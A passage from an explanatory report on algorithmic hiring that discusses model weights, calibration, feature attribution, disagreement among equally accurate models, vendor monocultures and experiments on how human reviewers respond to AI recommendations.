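Whether an employer should use a weight is a separate question from whether the weight is accurate. Many American states limit how much car insurers can consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, child or parent. The resulting financial trouble may well predict insurance claims, but legislators thought it wrong to charge people more for something they couldn't control. An employer could take the same view of time spent nursing a parent, and data about past hires couldn't show that view to be mistaken.

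### Changing one weight by hand

Suppose the model owner agrees with Applicant A and changes the weight on gaps from −0.6 to −0.2. People with no gap are half a standard deviation below the average, so they used to gain 0.30 and now gain 0.10. Applicant B has no gap, average experience and a test result of 0.2. Her score falls from 0.46 to 0.26 and her probability from 0.61 to 0.56. The software used to advance her and now rejects her, although nobody has looked at her file or changed their mind about her.

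The change can also break the model's calibration. In a calibrated model, about 66% of the people given a probability of 0.66 turn out well. The cost rule for thresholds relies on this. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the rule is the best way to use a calibrated score, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank people aren't enough. If the original model was calibrated, about 52% of people who scored the same as Applicant A would earn good appraisals. If that was also true of those with long gaps, raising their probability to 0.66 would lead the employer to expect about a third of them to disappoint, when nearly half would. The threshold of 0.6 would then no longer mean that a wasted interview is 1.5 times as bad as a missed worker.

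Changing the weight might instead improve calibration, if old data had made the original weight wrong. The model owner can only tell whether calibration has improved or worsened by comparing predictions with new outcomes. An owner who wants a milder weight should at least retrain the other weights with that one held fixed, then check the predicted probabilities again.

If the employer objects to the weight on moral grounds, it may do better to change the threshold for advancing applicants than to change the forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that calibrated probabilities let an organisation move its threshold without retraining when there is a change in how serious each kind of error is. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* adds that the threshold can differ between cases if the seriousness of the errors does. So the employer could keep Applicant A's probability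 at 0.52, decide that wrongly rejecting a carer is as bad as wasting an interview, and advance carers at 0.5. This may raise legal questions, but an explicit policy is easier to challenge than one hidden in a supposed prediction.

### Models with no single weight to dispute

Many models have no single number for the effect of employment gaps. Developers often explain such a model's scores by feature attribution, which divides one applicant's score among her features after the model has produced it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods and argue that each depends on assumptions users rarely see.

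A well-known family of methods uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group. Imagine revealing Applicant A's features one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

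Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features without feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The values add up to the difference between Applicant A's score and the expected score when nothing is known about her. In the three-feature model, with an average applicant as the starting point, her values are 0.50, 0.48 and −0.90. These are the weights multiplied by her features, so the method adds no information for a simple model.

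v(S) is difficult to calculate because the model can't produce a score with features missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in their place. This example leaves out experience and test results. Suppose the files also record sex, which the model doesn't use, and women's gaps are on average half a standard deviation longer than the overall average.

One method replaces an unknown gap with the average for all applicants. Revealing that Applicant A is a woman then doesn't change her expected score, so sex gets 0 and the gap gets −0.90. Another method uses the gap typical of applicants who share whatever has been revealed so far. If her sex is revealed first, her expected gap rises to 0.5 and her expected score falls by 0.30, and revealing her actual gap lowers the score by another 0.60. If the gap is revealed first, it lowers the score by the full 0.90 and her sex adds nothing. Averaging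 the two orders gives −0.15 for sex and −0.75 for the gap.

Both calculations are correct, so in a discrimination dispute the employer could truthfully report that sex contributed nothing to the score, and Applicant A could truthfully report that it contributed −0.15. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of handling missing features are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of each other, which is rare in employment records.

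The credit each feature gets also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use the example of multiplying two features together. In hiring, this could be a model that adds one point only for people who have both a licence and a recent course. If an applicant with both is compared with somebody who has neither, the licence and the course each get half a point. If she is compared with somebody who has only the licence, the course gets the whole point.

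Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that leading explanation methods often disagree in practice and that practitioners have no principled way of choosing between them. According to Sarpong and Commey, that study compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are in the same order. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that several popular methods consistently give credit to features that have no connection with the outcome, like the coaching record. The exact Shapley calculation also needs a value for every combination of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

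An attribution can still show a reviewer which entries to check. If it attributes most of a low score to the gap, she should check that the gap's length is right. She can test whether the gap changed the result by entering a shorter one and running the model again, which doesn't depend on any attribution method. However, an attribution doesn't give the model owner a number to change. To reduce the effect of gaps, the owner would have to remove the feature, restrict how the model can use it, or retrain on different data. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations of this kind improve reviewers' decisions.

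### What applicants can dispute when a language model screens them

A language model that reads CVs has billions of weights, and no single one determines how much an employment gap counts. But people can dispute the model's instructions, which version was used, the evidence it quotes, and whether it gives the same answer when it reads the same CV twice.

The instructions include the prompt and often a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what meets each one. A line such as "no gaps longer than a year" is closer to a reason than a weight of −0.6, because somebody wrote it and Applicant A can ask them why. Small changes of wording may matter less than people fear. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had people rephrase a screening prompt without changing its meaning. On average, criterion validity (broadly, how well a test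 tracks what it is meant to measure) fell by 0.06, and discriminant validity (broadly, how well it ignores what it should ignore) rose by 0.07. However, individual applicants' results could change even if these averages didn't.

The choice of model can matter much more. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models assessed the same CVs and did not all reach the same final verdict on 39% of them. An employer that switches models is in effect changing its standards, and may do so without knowing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes main runs that requested the "latest" version of a judging model called Jev without logging which version responded. An employer that did this couldn't be sure of re-examining Applicant A with the model that had rejected her.

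The same work measured how often verdicts changed when the same model judged the same material again. Over five runs on chemistry answers, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items. All of these items had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. Luna, a language model, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. These tests did not involve hiring, but they suggest that applicants near the cut-off most need a second run.

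Presentation can also change a result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote up the same qualifications with different wording, layout and polish, and discarded any version that altered the underlying evidence. They tested open models in six set-ups and found that those better at identifying the stronger candidates did not necessarily give more stable results when only the presentation changed. An employer that has checked only its software's accuracy therefore doesn't know whether a better-formatted CV would have got Applicant A through.

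In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested software that withholds a recommendation when the evidence is thin or the result unstable. The software assessed written answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each answer, a language model judged three criteria and quoted the passages it relied on, and a program checked that the quoted words appeared in the answer. The software recommended advancing a candidate only if all three criteria had positive evidence, and recommended against it if any had negative evidence. Otherwise it deferred. It also compared three wordings of the same answer. If it had classed them as equivalent, it deferred all three unless they got the same recommendation, either for or against advancing the candidate.

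Distinguishing missing evidence from negative evidence is valuable. An unexplained gap on Applicant A's CV doesn't show that her skills have faded. Under rules like these, it would lead to a question instead of a rejection. The three-feature model can't make that distinction.

In the final test of 216 answers, the full system gave a definite recommendation for 85%, and 3.8% of those recommendations disagreed with the reference judgments. A simpler version, which looked for evidence but didn't check quotations or stability, gave recommendations for 93%, with 4.5% disagreement. Software that only added up scores had the least disagreement, 1.95%, but gave recommendations for just 71%. The stability check withheld 11 recommendations that would otherwise have gone through, ten of which agreed with the reference. All ten came from sets of three wordings in which two led to "advance" and one to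 "defer", so a single "defer" was enough to withhold the recommendation. The check had looked more useful in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld disagreed with the reference.

It is hard to know how far these findings apply to real interviews, because a language model wrote all the answers and the same family of models produced most of the reference judgments. The quotation check had few errors to catch, and a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. Alsayed also warns that deferring a case is not human oversight, because someone still has to collect the missing evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

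### Evidence that the objective changes who gets in

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the best evidence here on disputes over objectives. It uses 88,666 applications to a large American company between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and the company hired about a tenth of the people it interviewed.

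The researchers built two models to choose the same number of interviewees as the recruiters had. Both predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The standard model picked the people with the highest predictions. The exploration model added a bonus for people whose records were unusual in the training data, on the grounds that the company would learn more by interviewing them:

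score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty about the applicant

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

The two models started with identical predictions, but one was designed to reward uncertainty, which led to a share of Black and Hispanic interviewees nearly six times as large. A recruiter checking individual files would have had no reason to notice that design decision. The exploration bonus might also help an applicant like Applicant A if few past hires had long gaps. The employer would then be advancing her to learn about people like her, which would have little to do with her merits.

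Li and colleagues also changed what the models predicted, which mattered more than most people would expect. When they trained the models to predict whether an applicant would receive an offer, whether or not she accepted it, the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell below 2% with the standard model and to about 15% with the exploration model. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model also had effects that are hard to guess. Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24% to 14% of interviewees, while Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%.

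Another comparison supports the complaint that a model may only copy past choices. Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate the company's recruiters. Where this model and the standard model favoured different interviewees, the company had hired only 5% to 8% of those favoured by the imitation model, compared with 17% to 20% of those favoured by the standard model. The recruiters also do not seem to have been skilled at rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview stage. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people let through by strict recruiters did no better than those let through by lenient ones.

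The study shows convincingly that objectives affect who gets an interview, but it provides much less evidence about which objective finds the best workers. This is mainly because the models never ran live, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants whom the company never interviewed would have fared, and because being hired is a human judgement. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings.

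### What to monitor

Monitoring means tracking how the whole system behaves over time, so that the people who control the weights, threshold and target learn when to reconsider them. Reviewing individual cases can't replace monitoring, because a single case can't show whether a model is calibrated.

The main obstacle is that new outcomes, like the old files, cover only people the employer let through. If the weight on gaps is too harsh, the software rejects the people who would prove it wrong. Li and colleagues updated their models after every 100 applicants, but they could add results only for people whom both the model and the company's recruiters had picked. In their simulation where Black applicants became steadily better qualified, the standard model took much longer to respond than the exploration model because it had been choosing so few of them.

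An employer can overcome this by advancing a few people from below the threshold at random. Interviewing an extra ten of the 850 applicants rejected in each round would gradually show how people like Applicant A perform, especially if most of the ten came from just below the threshold. The employer would have to be willing to hire some of them, since interviews alone don't produce appraisals.

How often an employer should check calibration depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. Suppose the model gave 100 new hires an average success probability of 0.66. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, chance alone could easily produce a success rate between 57% and 75%. With 25 hires, the range is about 47% to 85%. A small employer that checks every month will therefore mostly see random variation.

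The sources don't set standard values for the triggers. The ones below are illustrations for an employer that receives 1,000 applications in each round.

| What to track | How often | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected entries | Every round | The same error twice: fix the software and recheck earlier rejections |
| Average and spread of each feature | Every round | Average gap moves by three months from the training files: check whether the weight still holds |
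| Share advancing, overall and by group | Every round | A shift that changes in the applicants don't explain: look for its cause |
| Success rate against predicted probability | After every 100 outcomes | A difference too large for chance: recalibrate or retrain |
| Success of people advanced from below the threshold | After every 30 outcomes | They do about as well as those just above it: reconsider the threshold and weights |
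| Overrides and the reasons for them | Monthly | Many concern one feature: send the dispute to the model owner |
| Model version, prompt and rubric | At every change | An unannounced change: stop and retest |
| Verdicts that change on a second run | Weekly, on 50 files | More changes than at launch: send cases near the line to a person |

A reviewer's overrides can help the model owner identify disputed weights. If a recruiter reverses 40 rejections in a month and 30 of them involve employment gaps, she is settling the same dispute over a weight one applicant at a time. The model owner can settle it for all applicants, but only if someone counts the overrides and passes on the reasons. The overrides may also reflect the recruiter's mistakes, so the employer needs to test her decisions as well as the model's.

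Each trigger needs a named person with the authority to act on it. The employer also has to decide what happens to people it has already rejected. If the model owner changes the weight on gaps in the spring, Applicant A gains nothing unless somebody rescores the recent rejections and contacts the people who would now advance.

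## Computational studies of equally accurate models

Several models are often about equally accurate but treat some of the same people differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. An older name is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people describe a crime in believable but conflicting ways. If Applicant A asks why employment gaps carry a weight of −0.6, the employer will probably answer that the weight comes from the most accurate model it could build, which assumes there is only one such model.

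### Two ways to count the people affected

Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are qualified. One model advances every qualified applicant except Juan, and another advances every one except Alice. A third misses both Bob and Carmelita. None of the models advances an unqualified applicant. The first two models each make one mistake in 1,000, so they are 99.9% accurate, not 99.99% as the published article states.

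| Model | Misses | Accuracy | Results that differ from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Juan | 99.9% | None |
| Second | Alice | 99.9% | 2 (Alice, Juan) |
| Third | Bob, Carmelita | 99.8% | 3 (Juan, Bob, Carmelita) |

One measure of multiplicity, usually called ambiguity, is the share of people whose result would change under at least one near-best model. Someone has to decide how much less accurate than the best model a near-best model can be. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points, all three models qualify and four of the 1,000 people could get a different result, so ambiguity is 0.4%.

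The other measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of results that would change if the employer replaced its model with a single near-best alternative. If the employer uses the first model, switching to the third would change the most results. Three would change, so discrepancy is 0.3%.

Both figures look negligible only because 990 of the applicants were unqualified and every model rejected them. Among the ten qualified applicants, ambiguity is 40% and discrepancy is 30%. Ambiguity matters more to an applicant, who wants to know whether an equally accurate model would have accepted her. Discrepancy measures how many decisions could change if an employer switched models.

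### How often good models disagree

In the most detailed recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) examined RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison after release. Using records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each person, they built simple scoring models with whole-number weights. They then searched for models whose error rate on the training data was within one percentage point of the best they had found, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, which left 78 models.

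The 78 models were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. But for about 30% of people, at least one model's prediction differed from the others. Both figures can be true because a single differing prediction is enough to put someone in the 30%, but it creates a disagreement in only 77 of the 3,003 possible pairs of models.

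Agreement of 91% is much higher than accuracy alone guarantees. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, because each wrong model disagrees with each right one. Total disagreement is greatest when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the single models Singh and Castillo started from, two models could agree on as few as 54% of people on average. The real models agreed far more often because they tended to misjudge the same people. This makes results more consistent, but it also means that switching models wouldn't help most of the people they misjudge.

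The models agreed this often even though their weights varied widely, and most of the disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. These results suggest that multiplicity is limited, but they come from one prison system and one simple type of model. The 78 models are also only a sample of the near-best ones, so a wider search could find more people whose result would change.

The evidence on hiring is more limited. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, used 2,779 records of applications to Canadian companies, taken from a survey of users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. They trained small neural networks to predict whether an application succeeded, and compared sets of 20 networks that performed about equally well. In some sets, the networks differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that controls the random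 parts of training. In others, they differed in their features or training settings.

Researchers often vary only the random seed, but Ganesh and colleagues found that this understates how much the predictions of equally accurate models differ. An employer that retrains its model several times on the same features and gets stable results could therefore be too confident in them. Ganesh and colleagues also found that predictions were less consistent for women than for men.

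When Ganesh and colleagues required networks to be similarly fair as well as similarly accurate, the networks disagreed more. Singh and Castillo, however, suspect that their own requirements reduced disagreement. The difference may arise because Singh and Castillo also fixed the direction in which each feature could move the score, which rules out many rival models. An employer therefore can't assume that a fairness check will reduce multiplicity, and would have to measure the effect.

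### What accuracy cannot settle

Suppose the employer's data support a second model just as well as the one it uses:

score = 0.4 × experience + 1.1 × test result − 0.2 × employment gap

Under this model, Applicant A would score 0.76, for a probability of 0.68, and the software would advance her. Applicant B, the earlier applicant with no employment gap, would score 0.32, for a probability of 0.58, and the software would reject her. The current model rejects A and advances B.

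If the two models predict equally well, the employer can't defend the weight of −0.6 as more accurate, and Applicant A can't defend −0.2 that way either. Changing one weight by hand can make a model's predictions worse, but here training has fitted all of each model's weights together.

Accuracy can still rule out bad models. The version of RisCanvi in use had a balanced accuracy of 55%, compared with about 70% for Singh and Castillo's new models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who returned to prison and its accuracy on those who didn't. More data may also show that one of two seemingly equal models is more accurate, but small differences are hard to measure. In a test on 1,881 people, chance could move a measured accuracy of 65% by two percentage points either way.

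Someone defending the choice between two equally accurate models therefore needs a reason other than accuracy. Singh and Castillo wanted smaller gaps between groups, and a guarantee that progress in rehabilitation would never raise a prisoner's score. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest choosing a model that is consistent with advice already given. Suppose a lender tells a refused borrower to raise her credit score by 50 points, and updates its model while she is doing so. If several new models are equally good, the lender can choose one that approves her when she returns.

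An employer could similarly prefer the second model because it penalizes people less for taking time out to care for a relative, or the first because it relies less on a test on which coaching raises scores. Applicant A can respond to reasons like these, but not to a correlation. When several models are equally accurate, "the weights simply came from the data" is a weaker excuse, because someone chose the model, even if only by accepting the first one the software produced.

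A recruiter usually can't argue on an applicant's behalf that an equally accurate model would have scored her differently. Reviewers who see only one model's score, as in an admissions experiment described later, don't know what another model would have given unless the model owner tells them. Even then, this argument doesn't help applicants whom all the equally accurate models reject.

### Different employers rejecting the same people

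When many employers buy from one vendor, the vendor's choice between equally accurate models can affect an applicant at all of those employers. Until recently, concern about this rested mostly on theory. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that asks applicants to play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

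For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. In the study, a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation. The researchers treated these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

The researchers found 42 models that were each shared by two employers, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other, but few people applied to both. More commonly, applications were linked by the applicant's game results. If someone applied for another job within 330 days, pymetrics reused her earlier results, so one bad session could affect her applications for most of a year.

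Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This calculation is rough because rejection rates varied, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more shared rejection than expected when they used each position's own rate.

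Not all of this excess is arbitrary, because employers that judged applicants separately and well would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. To justify using independence as a baseline, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which 108 large American companies received 83,000 fictitious applications. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent, but the experimenters had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the companies had few differences in quality to agree about.

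Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear depending on the baseline the analyst chooses. In the pymetrics data, some people failed the screening for every position they applied for. The study didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so it is unknown how many of these people would have done the work well.

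Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether rejected people could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, though a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter. Because people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with those that had actually screened that person. People would have to apply to 25 of these to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if rejections were independent.

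*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses instead on which candidates ultimately get jobs. This is a useful challenge, because when one applicant loses a job, someone else usually gets it, and a count of rejections omits that person. But if exclusion by nearly every employer needs a justification, as argued earlier, telling the excluded person that others got the jobs isn't enough.

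### Choosing a model at random

Creel and Hellman propose keeping several good models and drawing one at random for each decision. If ten employers all use a model that wrongly rejects Juan, he is rejected ten times. If each employer instead chooses independently, with equal odds, between that model and one that wrongly rejects Alice, Juan and Alice each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. Each employer still rejects one qualified person, so its accuracy doesn't change. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) similarly favours controlled multiplicity where shared rejection is a greater concern than arbitrariness in individual decisions.

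Random choice among models works only if each employer draws separately. If a vendor picks one model at random for Juan and sends its result to all ten employers, he has a one-in-two chance of being rejected everywhere. Random choice also doesn't help people whom every good model rejects. Training on different data might help some of them, but Ganesh and colleagues point out that new data can be expensive to collect. Even training several versions may be impractical for vendors with very large models.

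Choosing a model at random doesn't give Juan a reason for his rejection, though the employer can explain why it draws at random and tell him which model it drew. Creel and Hellman see it as an advantage of random choice that everyone who advances was selected by a good model. But an equally good model would have selected Juan, and nothing he could say about himself would have changed the draw. His rejection therefore fails the third condition of the test for reason-giving, that a good answer can change the result.

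Randomisation also faces practical objections. Singh and Castillo note that people often dislike it. An applicant could keep reapplying until she got a favourable draw, unless the employer reused the first model it drew for her.

Employers could avoid the lottery by combining the models' predictions. Singh and Castillo object that this makes the result harder to interpret. If every employer used the same combination, they could also all reject the same applicants again. For prisoners, Singh and Castillo prefer to use the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment.

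| Result on the 2019 releases | Single model (average) | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted to return to prison | 43.0% of those who didn't | 27.8% |
| Wrongly predicted not to return | 17.0% of those who did | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The lenient rule had higher balanced accuracy than random choice or combining the models. Part of its success may come from the training data, which for releases from 2015 to 2018 included only people who had returned to prison, because the five-year follow-up wasn't complete for the others. The single models therefore probably overestimated risk, and taking the lowest score would have partly corrected this. The rule misses many more people who do return to prison, which Singh and Castillo acknowledge as a harm to public safety.

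The equivalent in hiring would be to advance anyone whom at least one good model would advance. Juan, Alice and Applicant A would all get through. This seems fairer to applicants than a lottery, but an employer with 150 interview places could soon run out of them. The principle also fits hiring less well, because giving one applicant the benefit of the doubt can mean that another loses her place.

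### How much a few overrides can change

By overriding a few decisions, a reviewer can in effect replace an employer's model with a different one. In Creel and Hellman's example, a recruiter who advances Juan and rejects Alice turns the first model's decisions into the second model's with only two overrides in 1,000 cases. Discrepancy therefore also indicates how much power a reviewer has, since it gives the number of overrides needed to match the decisions of the near-best model that differs most from the one in use.

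Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, simulated an overseer who could change no more than 1% of decisions. They used a standard set of 506 records on housing in Boston and trained a logistic model to predict whether prices were above the median. The model's objective included penalties for decisions linked to two sensitive features, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate:

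objective = fit to the data − 0.5 × link with first feature − 0.25 × link with second feature

The numbers 0.5 and 0.25 represent the priorities of whoever sets the policy. The researchers found a wide range of other pairs that would have led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. An overseer could therefore match the results of a policy with quite different priorities by changing about five decisions. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that even this small allowance transfers some power from the policy-maker to the overseer. A less dramatic reading is that the exact priorities made little difference to the decisions.

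Their second experiment is more worrying for employers. The simulated overseer corrected randomly chosen decisions to match the recorded outcomes, as a well-informed expert might. As corrections increased, the decisions became more closely linked to the sensitive features, because the recorded outcomes were themselves biased. The effect varied widely between runs with the same number of corrections, so it also depended on which cases the overseer changed.

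A recruiter could do something similar without noticing. Suppose an employer chooses the model that gives less weight to career gaps because it suspects that managers marked people down for taking time out. A recruiter who rejects applicants with gaps because she knows how such people were appraised in the past would be undoing the employer's policy. She may be good at predicting appraisals, but the employer had decided to rely on them less.

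In a third experiment, two overseers each handled part of the population. Even when both pursued the policy-maker's goals within their own part, the combined results differed from those of applying the goals to everyone at once. The experiment is weak evidence that dividing oversight has this effect. The differences were about as large as their standard errors, so chance could explain them, and accuracy on new data was between 45% and 55%, about the same as a coin toss. The effect is still plausible, since neither overseer could see the overall balance.

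No people took part in these simulations, so they show how much an overseer could change but not how real reviewers behave. How much a 1% limit restricts a reviewer depends on the models. On average, two of the Catalan models differed on about 9% of people, so a reviewer limited to 1% usually couldn't turn one model's decisions into another's. But with 1,000 applicants, the same limit allows ten overrides, which is more than enough to switch between any of the models that miss Juan, Alice, or Bob and Carmelita. An employer that wants to cap overrides should first find out how many results differ between its model and the near-best alternatives.

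## Laboratory and online experiments on reviewers

Simulations can show how many decisions an override would change, but finding out which decisions reviewers choose to override requires experiments with people. Researchers usually give all participants the same files and randomly vary the advice on the screen. If groups shown different advice make choices that differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

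Reviewers must be fairly good at finding mistakes for their overrides to help. Suppose software classifies 80 of 100 applicants correctly. A reviewer who overrides 20 results at random would fix about four mistakes and reverse about 16 correct results, leaving 68 correct. When the decision is yes or no, overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides correct mistakes. Since only a fifth of these results are wrong, the reviewer's overrides must correct mistakes more than two and a half times as often as random overrides would.

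### Catching bad recommendations

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using profiles with nine items such as favourite subject and family background. For each of 20 students, they received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers made 108 participants submit the recommendation unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it.

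Participants' adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles (ranks out of 100) in the group that could adjust and 17.4 in the group that couldn't. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving whatever they were shown. But they changed recommendations with errors of at least 26 percentiles slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by a smaller amount when they did (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake".

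This seems a little harsh, because the participants had no more information than the model. A large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and the profile may have contained no sign of this. The experiment is good evidence that people shouldn't tinker with a prediction when they have no extra information. It is much weaker evidence about whether a recruiter would catch a mistake that is visible in the file, such as the temporary contract that the software missed on Applicant A's CV.

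Bad advice can also mislead people who would otherwise have judged for themselves. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system and found that incorrect support affected their judgments (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*).

Biased advice is particularly hard to catch because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States shortlisted candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high-status and half low-status. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were White and two came from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the researchers matched these four CVs for quality. The fifth man was unqualified, so anyone who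 avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The advice came from simulated software. Some of it was balanced, some favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had favoured White candidates in the researchers' tests, and some recommended candidates from only one group. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

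| Software's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the software's bias was moderate, people's choices matched its recommendations so closely that Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference. When the bias was extreme, people resisted a little. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the lead author, Kyra Wilson, says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The figures are more discouraging, because people mostly followed the software even when it recommended every White candidate and nobody else, which is about as obvious as bias can be. However, each participant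 saw such one-sided advice only once.

However, participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. They had four equally good candidates for three places, and it is reasonable to let software break a tie if you think its recommendation might be informative. The harm comes from breaking thousands of ties in the same direction, which no recruiter can see from one shortlist. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because software recommended someone else. Participants chose the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which the researchers then excluded, even though the software never recommended him. Many of these participants probably weren't reading very carefully.

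Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how readily someone connects racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13% more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes. The evidence is weak, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

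Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

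One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and a third from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the second and third groups which AI they had, and warned the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning does not seem to have made people more sceptical, because the two groups were equally likely to follow the AI's advice. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

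The Commission's summaries of this experiment appear to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) says that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) says that they were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both could be true if the professionals rarely followed either.

The professionals may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it. The generic hiring model was more accurate on the researchers' figures (91% against 85%), so following it could have paid better. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. A reviewer who thinks this way needs her employer to tell her to act on bias more than she needs help spotting it.

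The fair AI's mixed results also show the limits of correcting the model alone. Beforehand, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, with Germans and Italians each favouring their own nationality. A model that ignored nationality did not remove this preference. Kaya and Bogers describe a similar result from an earlier study, in which people chose from gender-balanced lists of candidates. Gender bias fell in some professions but persisted in those where people had strong preferences.

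### Showing reviewers the weights

Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Everyone who received advice saw this information, so the experiment can't measure its effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, isolated the effect of seeing a model's weights in four experiments with 3,800 people.

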